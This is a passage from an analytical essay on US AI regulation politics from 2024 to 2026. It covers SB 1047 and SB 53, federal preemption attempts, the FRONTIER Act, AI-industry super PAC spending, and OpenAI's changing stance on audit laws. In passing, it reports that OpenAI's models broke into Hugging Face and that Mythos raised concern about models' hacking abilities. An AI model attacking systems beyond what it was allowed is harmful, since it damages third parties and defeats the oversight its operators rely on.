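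Congress had shown that it could study AI, but neither the act nor the framework required developers to do anything. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied on behalf of the co-sponsor Encode Justice that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state. Wiener made much the same complaint, noting that Congress had not even passed a data privacy law.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, so he did not adopt the objection that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government. Some other opponents of the bill also saw a role for states. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed SB 1047, but its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that California had a chance to lead on AI regulation.

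Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, then took the members of Congress at their word and asked those who had sought the veto to lead on a national law, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). More than two years later, Congress has still passed no law on frontier models, so if the states had waited too, the country would have none.

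### Laws written to give way

Another reason for states to act first, Revanur told 80,000 Hours, is that even a modest law builds a state's capacity to regulate. The state could then respond quickly if AI became dangerous while Congress was idle. She admitted that states have less expertise than the federal government and are often worse at protecting companies' secrets.

Drafters also learned to leave some room for federal rules. SB 1047's clause yielding to federal law only repeated what the Constitution requires. SB 53 has a more useful clause, but it covers only incident reports. If the federal government adopts reporting rules that are at least as strict, the state can accept compliance with those instead. A company could then report an incident once, though California would still require its safety plan and other disclosures. The clause doesn't help if Congress blocks state laws without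 writing rules to replace them.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives' version of the budget bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz and then turned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

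When the House voted on this first attempt at a moratorium, SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and New York's legislature had not yet passed the RAISE Act, so neither bill can have provoked it. SB 1047 may have contributed, along with Colorado's broader 2024 law on bias in automated decisions. The Senate's vote did matter to SB 53, because later that month Wiener added his disclosure rules, which California probably could not have enforced under the moratorium.

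In November, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Office of Representative Matsui (2025) released a letter to congressional leaders opposing both this plan and a planned executive order. Republicans dropped preemption from the bill.

By then SB 53 was law and the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, so preemption would have cancelled an enacted frontier AI law for the first time. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted to spare state laws that protected children or prevented fraud, but Trump's opposition to safety laws like the RAISE Act seemed unlikely to fade. The laws that safety advocates had won were therefore among the most likely to be preempted in a compromise.

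### What an executive order can do

After failing to get Congress to block state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and it cut off certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can make a state law expensive to defend, but only an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, can override it.

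Hochul signed the weakened RAISE Act eight days later. By June 2026, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Colorado retreated in May 2026, when its governor signed a milder replacement for its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not the only cause, since Colorado had amended the law before. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission could not preempt state law.

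SB 53 and the RAISE Act were harder to attack than Colorado's law in one respect, because they mainly required disclosure from large developers and did not regulate ordinary businesses. They gave the White House a reason to want preemption, but they were poor examples of the burdens it complained about.

### The White House after Mythos

In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its view of frontier AI changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Bullock describes an executive order for voluntary pre-release tests of models' hacking abilities, led by the National Security Agency, and reports that officials talked about compulsory licensing. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

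This made the White House more willing to control frontier models itself, but no more willing to let states do it. In June it offered to support federal online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Even its federal plans were limited. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. The same month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

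The more important change came in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner and found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required safety plans, incident reports and outside audits from frontier developers, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

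Bullock considered the federal duties in the draft the best yet proposed, but thought the bill as a whole would do more harm than good because it would override too much state law. It would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he expected courts to judge a law by its practical effect. The Supreme Court had done this when it struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Congress had barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban did so in effect. A state law on children's chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

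The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the state frontier laws in place. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's text, and Bullock assumed those laws would no longer apply.

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. Peters, a co-sponsor who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

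In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let Illinois keep any rule that protected people better than the federal law did. The federal minimum wage works this way, since a state may set a higher wage but not a lower one.

### State laws as bargaining power

Revanur argues for acting in the states because state laws would give advocates something to fall back on if negotiations in Congress failed. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption usually have to win over some of its opponents. Budget bills are exempt, which is one reason supporters put the moratorium in one. She told 80,000 Hours that those opponents won't negotiate unless Congress offers something stronger than the states already have.

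If Congress had offered in 2024 to make developers publish safety plans in return for an end to state laws, advocates would have gained the plans and given up only the chance of future state laws. After SB 53, the same deal would require them to give up a law that already required such plans. After the Illinois law, they would also lose the audits. Each state law raises the minimum they can reasonably accept from Congress, even if the law does little. Revanur thought that without SB 53, Congress might have offered a purely voluntary scheme, or one that ignored models used only inside a company.

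She said this shortly before the June draft came out, and the draft fits her argument. Bullock found that parts of its disclosure section copied SB 53 "almost verbatim", but the draft went beyond the state laws by letting a federal agency license auditors and set minimum standards for safety plans. He used xAI to show why minimum standards matter. The company's published plan satisfies SB 53 with a brief, general account of what it does, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

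The table sets the offers in Congress beside the state frontier laws in force or signed at the time.

| Proposal | State frontier laws | What Congress would have required of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | None | Essentially nothing |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | California | Another moratorium, with no known frontier duties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | California and New York | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
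| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | California, New York and Illinois | Similar duties, with much narrower preemption |

The offers improved as states passed more laws, but not immediately. SB 53 had been law for two months when Republicans tried to use the defence bill, and they still proposed a moratorium. The terms became much better only after Mythos, and Trahan gave Mythos as her reason. The state laws may therefore have done little to bring the two parties together. But once Obernolte and Trahan were negotiating, SB 53 gave them a text that developers were already following.

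### A common enemy

The people who fought preemption had little else in common. Revanur listed family-first conservatives, mothers who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors. Encode and ARI helped keep the coalition together, partly through monthly calls with hundreds of allies. By the spring of 2026, Revanur said they were in their third preemption fight.

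On 16 June 2026, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) also asked Congress to take preemption out of the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The next day, a disability rights centre and progressive groups in Trahan's state sent her a similar request.

Groups can oppose a moratorium without agreeing on much else. A singer wants to keep Tennessee's law on voices, a parent wants to keep a state's chatbot rules, and a safety advocate wants to keep SB 53. All three get what they want if Congress does nothing, and none needs to know what the others' laws say. To write a federal bill together, they would have to agree on which problems to address first and how much regulation each could accept. A bill can also fail in committee or in either chamber, so the coalition needed to stop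 it in only one place.

Supporters of preemption had a harder job than opponents because they had to agree on a replacement. Revanur said that the White House, companies and trade associations could not settle how much to concede. The White House's June offer can be read as an attempt to divide the opponents instead. It included the Kids Online Safety Act, which appeals to parents' groups, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect performers from digital imitations. Neither bill would address catastrophic risk.

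The FRONTIER Act divided the coalition more successfully by conceding much of what its members wanted. In *What They're Saying*, published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, though he thought important problems remained. Bullock, who had advised against passing the draft, called the new version the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Leicht had long wanted to trade relief from state laws for federal safety rules, and he thought this trade was worth pursuing. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, later endorsed the bill too, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases.

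This is roughly what one would expect from Revanur's argument, since some opponents of preemption became willing to talk once they were offered more than states already had. It also shows that the coalition was united against particular terms. With state laws on children and AI use protected, many of its members have less reason to help defend SB 53 next time.

### What state action may have cost

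Critics of state action can accept all of this and still think state action is a mistake, because every state that regulates AI gives companies a stronger reason to seek relief in Congress. Before 2024 there was no frontier law to preempt, so companies had little reason to spend political effort on the subject. SB 1047 showed the industry what a large state might do, and in less than two years advocates had to fight off a moratorium, a rider to the defence bill and an executive order. If they had lost any of the votes in Congress, they might have been left with no state or federal law, and no chance of either for years.

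Differing state rules also impose real costs, although the frontier laws are a poor example. A large developer that reports within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, will be early for most reports in California. But if each state wrote different rules and complying with each set cost $1 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6 percent of it on three such laws and 10 percent on fifty. State laws on the uses of AI affect far smaller businesses, for which even a few sets of rules could be expensive.

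Bullock adds that some of this work may be beyond any state. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits, so he shares Labenz's worry about lenient auditors. New York's new office can write rules, but a state financial regulator may struggle, legally and practically, to oversee software companies in California. He thinks the federal government needs to start training regulators now, because it cannot do so in the middle of a crisis. Without that preparation, officials in the Fable episode improvised with export laws meant for other purposes. If the fight to protect state laws delays a federal agency, that delay counts against those laws.

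Bargaining power can also stop Congress from reaching a deal. In 2022 Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected to a national privacy bill because it gave Californians weaker protection than their own state's laws. The full House never voted on the bill, so Americans in states without privacy laws got no new protection from Congress. Pelosi's objection followed the same reasoning as Revanur's argument, though two years later she opposed SB 1047.

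Waiting for Congress would have avoided these costs only if Congress had acted, and there is little sign that it would have. Even in September 2026, after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

### Evidence that could settle it

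Revanur's account and her critics' can both be partly true, since a state law might provoke preemption and also improve its terms. The timing counts somewhat against the critics, because the House voted for the moratorium before any state had a frontier law. But the critics could reply that companies were reacting to SB 1047 and to what they expected states to pass next. Emails or testimony from the people who wrote the moratorium would help show what prompted it. If they were mainly worried about Colorado's law and the hundreds of other state AI bills, then SB 53 did not cause the fight over preemption, and dropping the bill would not have ended that fight.

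The drafts of the Great American AI Act would be the best test of the bargaining argument. Obernolte and Trahan negotiated for months while the Illinois bill was moving through the legislature. If they added audits to their draft only once Illinois seemed likely to require them, state action probably strengthened the federal proposal. If audits were there from the start, or appeared immediately after Mythos, advances in AI were a larger reason for including them.

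The next Congress will be another test. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says Democrats will control both chambers from January and expects that a federal standard is possible but that the patchwork of state laws will remain. Londono (2026), who argues for light rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must still get past Trump. Trahan's floor would let states keep their stronger laws and give companies little of the uniformity they want, so it may lose the Republican votes needed to override a veto. If she has to give up the floor to get those votes, the duties she wins in exchange will show how much bargaining power the state laws gave her.

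## The cost of a hostile tech industry

While advocates were fighting preemption in Congress, technology investors were spending tens of millions of dollars trying to influence congressional elections. Some people think the safety movement helped provoke this spending by fighting potential allies. Others think the industry would have resisted any binding rule, and that advocates' real mistake was having too little money and too few votes of their own.

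### Looking for common ground

Dean Ball argued for cooperation the day after the veto. He did not want safety advocates to join the general opposition to AI, and he wrote in Hyperdimensional that some of the bill's supporters seemed to be threatening a "revenge arc". He thought safety advocates' ideas about intelligence were "often hopelessly naïve", but he credited them with seeing the future coming long before he did.

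Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, and wrote on TheZvi that the chance to make a deal would not last. He was much harder on the bill's opponents than Ball was. He called it insane that some had treated the veto as good news because it made safety advocates sad, and he thought many had lied about the bill. He wanted cooperation as much as Ball did, but he expected the opponents to do more of the changing.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement on the day of the veto that the fight had shown that some companies' calls for responsible AI were only "PR aircover" for their business and investment strategies. He called this a key lesson for future campaigns, though he also said the bill had encouraged companies, academics and lawmakers to work together.

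Wiener had made a similar point in August 2024, when OpenAI came out against the bill. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he replied that SB 1047 asked AI companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly promised to perform. If a company means to keep such a promise, a law requiring it should add little burden. Opposing the bill doesn't necessarily show bad faith, though, since a company may fully intend to test its models and still not want a court to decide whether it tested them well enough.

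SB 53 helped show which explanation was right, because it created no new liability. A company that had objected only to liability could have supported it, as Anthropic did. OpenAI instead asked California to accept other forms of compliance, which would have spared it from publishing a safety plan. Its letter to Newsom also warned against a liability regime that would drive startups out of the state, although the bill contained no such regime. This supports Hendrycks's explanation, at least for OpenAI's conduct in 2025.

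Ball's argument applies better to individuals than to companies. He changed his mind about a bill after reading a better draft. An investment firm with billions of dollars in AI startups has a financial reason to oppose regulation, and that reason might remain even if a bill were better drafted.

### From public campaign to subpoena

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and trade groups fought SB 1047 mostly in public. Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode co-sponsored the bill, told 80,000 Hours there was an "absolute firestorm on Twitter". She said Encode was also at a less visible disadvantage because the large technology companies' lobbyists had spent five, ten or fifteen years building relationships with politicians, often before AI was an issue, while Encode had only just arrived.

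By 2025 the companies were relying more on those relationships. Transformer cited a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the past year. OpenAI was also fighting Encode in court. In August, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Several other non-profits that had criticised the company also received subpoenas. Transformer's weekly briefing, *SB 53 might actually pass*, mentioned the subpoenas in its headline.

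The subpoena was part of a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI over the company's plan to become a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. In October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He believed the company was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

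Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode had quickly taken Musk's side without fully disclosing who funded it, and that OpenAI therefore had good reason to ask whether Musk was behind it. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

Kwon's account explains the questions about money, but it explains the request for messages about SB 53 less well, because the bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was behind the bill as well, since he had supported SB 1047. Whatever the motive, a small non-profit had to pay lawyers to answer one of the world's richest startups in the middle of a legislative campaign. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this did not seem great, and that saying so might put his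 career at risk.

SB 1047 is only partly to blame for this. Encode had also opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and the two would have quarreled over that even if Wiener had never written a bill.

### Where Leading the Future came from

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Fortune (2025), it launched in August 2025 with $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and planned to support friendly politicians in both parties. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) also names as a backer Ron Conway, the investor whom Scott Alexander suspected of talking Newsom into the veto.

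The best evidence that SB 1047 caused the spending is who paid for it and whom it targeted. The firm that led the campaign against the bill became one of the network's main funders, and the network's first target was Alex Bores, whose RAISE Act was partly a response to SB 1047's critics. Investors who had watched a state legislature pass SB 1047 by a wide margin had good reason to fear the next bill. Soares thought SB 1047 had also hardened Cruz and Vance against regulation, though both seem to have formed their views for other reasons.

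Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the founders of Leading the Future modelled it on Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency super PACs that spent about $135 million with its affiliates in the 2024 elections. Fairshake offered to help politicians who supported crypto and told those who did not that it would "tear you apart". Its spokesman and media strategist, Josh Vlasto, co-founded Leading the Future and runs it with Zac Moffatt, according to *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes the group's close ties to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that had worked on the crypto campaign.

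Leading the Future's use of Fairshake's method does not rule out SB 1047 as its motive, but the timing suggests other causes. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Ben Horowitz announced that Andreessen Horowitz would support candidates who favoured technology and oppose those who wanted to hold it back. The firm was already giving money to Fairshake. Leading the Future appeared eleven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but only eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The industry had already won in California, so its heavy defeat in the Senate gave it an obvious reason to spend money on congressional elections.

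SB 1047 probably made AI investors angrier and drew their attention to safety advocates in particular. But they would probably have got involved in the 2026 elections even without the bill. Colorado had already passed a broad AI law, other states were considering hundreds of bills, and Fairshake seemed to have shown that election spending worked. Only the donors' private discussions could settle the question.

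### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future pledged to keep Bores out of Congress. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and the network presented its attack as payback for his work on the RAISE Act. It promised to do the same to other politicians across the country.

The network could not have attacked very many legislators. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, it had raised more than $75 million and spent $8 million of that against Bores, so the whole sum would have paid for about nine such campaigns. The strategy therefore depended on frightening legislators the network would never attack.

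This time the safety side also had money. Super PACs that favoured strict AI rules spent more than $18 million on advertisements for Bores. Most of it came from Public First Action, part of a network co-led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Politico reports that the group spent roughly $12 million, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports about $15 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, closer to Politico's figure.

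The two networks spent 42 percent of their 2026 primary money on that one seat. The attacks seem to have helped Bores at first. Shortly before the vote, Piper (2026) pointed out in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after the attacks began.

Bores still lost, finishing a close second in a field of five to Micah Lasher, another member of the New York Assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. He was further from the industry's position on data centres than Bores, because he supported a moratorium on building them.

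Politico collected four readings of the result:

| | Position | Reading of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Co-leads Public First | A "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed that AI safety could raise money |
| Nathan Calvin | General counsel of Encode | Leading the Future entered the race as a frightening force and left it without scaring politicians much |
| Dean Ball | About to join OpenAI | The network could reasonably have backed Bores, since Lasher might be worse for the industry |
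| Adam Kovacevich | Runs the trade group Chamber of Progress | Advocates were trying to spin an embarrassing loss |

The result supports Kovacevich's view. Leading the Future said it would stop Bores, and he lost, although his supporters spent more than twice as much as the network did. A legislator considering an AI bill might reasonably notice that. But the race was close, and nobody can say whether the attacks hurt Bores more than the attention they brought helped him. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

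Calvin's claim is about deterrence, so the behaviour of other politicians is a better test of it than the result in Manhattan. Leading the Future said little about its victory, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. The Illinois House had passed its audit bill unanimously in May, at the height of the campaign against Bores. Legislators there do not seem to have been afraid, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the bill made it a safer vote. Some politicians still wanted to stay on good terms with the network. An Oregon congresswoman it had endorsed distanced herself from it and then backtracked, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

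Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, which has its own interest in how the government regulates its competitors. So safety advocates had answered the industry partly with money from another part of it. If Anthropic's priorities diverge from theirs, for example over how strict an audit should be, advocates would find it hard to replace the money. The funding also helps politicians such as Cruz, who already suspected regulatory capture, make their case.

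In 2024, Ball had told safety advocates not to treat everyone who opposed SB 1047 as an enemy. Now he suggested that the industry had made the same mistake with Bores, who had accepted many of the developers' edits to his bill. If Ball was right, both sides had lost something by refusing to bargain with people whose views were close to their own.

### What the November results show

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs had changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleged that routing money this way broke federal disclosure rules. By the end of the year, the network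 had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its largest bet on a competitive race failed. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

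The crypto industry did no better with the original method. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Those PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto accounted for about two thirds of the year's combined spending, so these figures mostly describe Fairshake and its allies.

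The crypto PAC Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes that record look much less impressive. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its reputation rested largely on having taken credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of the PACs' influence comes from politicians' fear of them, which should now be weaker.

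This is bad news for Leading the Future, but it does not show that voters punished candidates for having AI super PAC support. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including candidates backed by Public First. Those Republicans might have lost in the national swing regardless of who paid for the advertisements. The November results are also limited evidence about the effect of AI money, because *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) found that AI super PACs had spent most of their $79 million before November.

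Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about them had helped Democrats win. Safety advocates can't count all of those votes as support for AI safety. A town worried about its electricity bills may be satisfied once the developer builds elsewhere, but moving the data centre doesn't make the models it runs any safer.

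Wiener won the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Connie Chan conceded after a count showed him leading her by 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). Pelosi, who had called SB 1047 "ill informed", had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Writing such a disputed AI bill had evidently not ended Wiener's career, though San Francisco voters knew him for much else.

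The race also somewhat supports Ball's view. Earlier in the year, Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC opposing another of Wiener's rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti. Garry Tan, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the super PAC's main backers. Two years after the veto, Tan and the safety movement's largest political network were funding the same campaign against a common opponent. They may not have agreed about AI at all, but neither had ruled the other out as a partner because of the fight over SB 1047.

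### Why OpenAI came to support audits

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against parts of SB 53, but in May 2026 it endorsed the Illinois audit bill, SB 315, which was stricter than SB 53. As recently as April, the company had endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for disasters.

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced SB 3444 in February. The bill would have shielded developers that met some basic transparency requirements from liability for certain disasters. According to PPC Land, these were disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. Charlie Bullock, who later praised the FRONTIER Act, called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time.

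In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, later called the blanket support an oversight, Clawdbytes reported. That is hard to believe, because the bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI" and the shield was its central provision.

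The order of events rules out some explanations of the change.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | Wiener had weakened the bill |
| August 2025 | Asked for another way to comply with SB 53 | The Senate had rejected the moratorium on state laws |
| April 2026 | Endorsed SB 3444 with its liability shield | Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores |
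| May 2026 | Disowned the shield, endorsed SB 315 and distanced itself from Leading the Future | Anthropic had announced Mythos, and critics had attacked SB 3444 |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face |

The endorsement of SB 315 came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain it, and neither can Bores's strong showing in June. Carson told Politico that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. That is possible, since Public First was already spending heavily by then. But any of three other developments could have been enough: Mythos had alarmed politicians in both parties, the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, and critics of SB 3444 had targeted OpenAI directly.

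Dissent among OpenAI's staff is a weaker explanation. Achiam had criticised the subpoenas, and in the summer of 2025 another employee wrote in a private post that they were concerned about "the vibes of what we've been putting out". But these complaints came months before OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 and did not prevent the endorsement, and nobody has publicly linked the change in May to a protest inside the company.

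Cooperation helped produce a bill that OpenAI could support. The Secure AI Project had backed SB 315 since its first version in February, and Anthropic supported it too. The bill's drafters had stayed close to the California and New York laws that OpenAI already had to prepare for. But cooperation cannot explain why OpenAI changed its mind when it did. By September 2025 Wiener had removed the audits from SB 53, and OpenAI still did not endorse it. Eight months later OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which included audits. If friendlier drafting had been the main cause, OpenAI should have found the weaker bill easier to support.

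There is also a commercial explanation. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. The expert added that the request could help OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors after the Hugging Face attack. The idea of hindering competitors fits the Illinois law only loosely, because the law burdens Meta and xAI but spares startups, and its audits cost little for a company that already intended to follow its own safety plan.

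Pressure therefore best explains the timing, and cooperation explains why a suitable bill was ready when the pressure came. This partly supports Hendrycks, because OpenAI's position on regulation changed along with its political interests. It also shows why advocates might want to keep talking to a company they distrust. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI later described SB 315 as one of the strongest frontier safety laws. That statement will make it awkward for the company to call a similar bill unworkable in another state.

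The rest of the industry did not follow Anthropic and OpenAI. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill still faced a fierce technology lobby, though neither company was part of it. These two leading developers were now asking for audits, but Andreessen Horowitz was still paying to elect people who would oppose audits. By one count, it had become the largest donor of the midterms, with $115.5 million.
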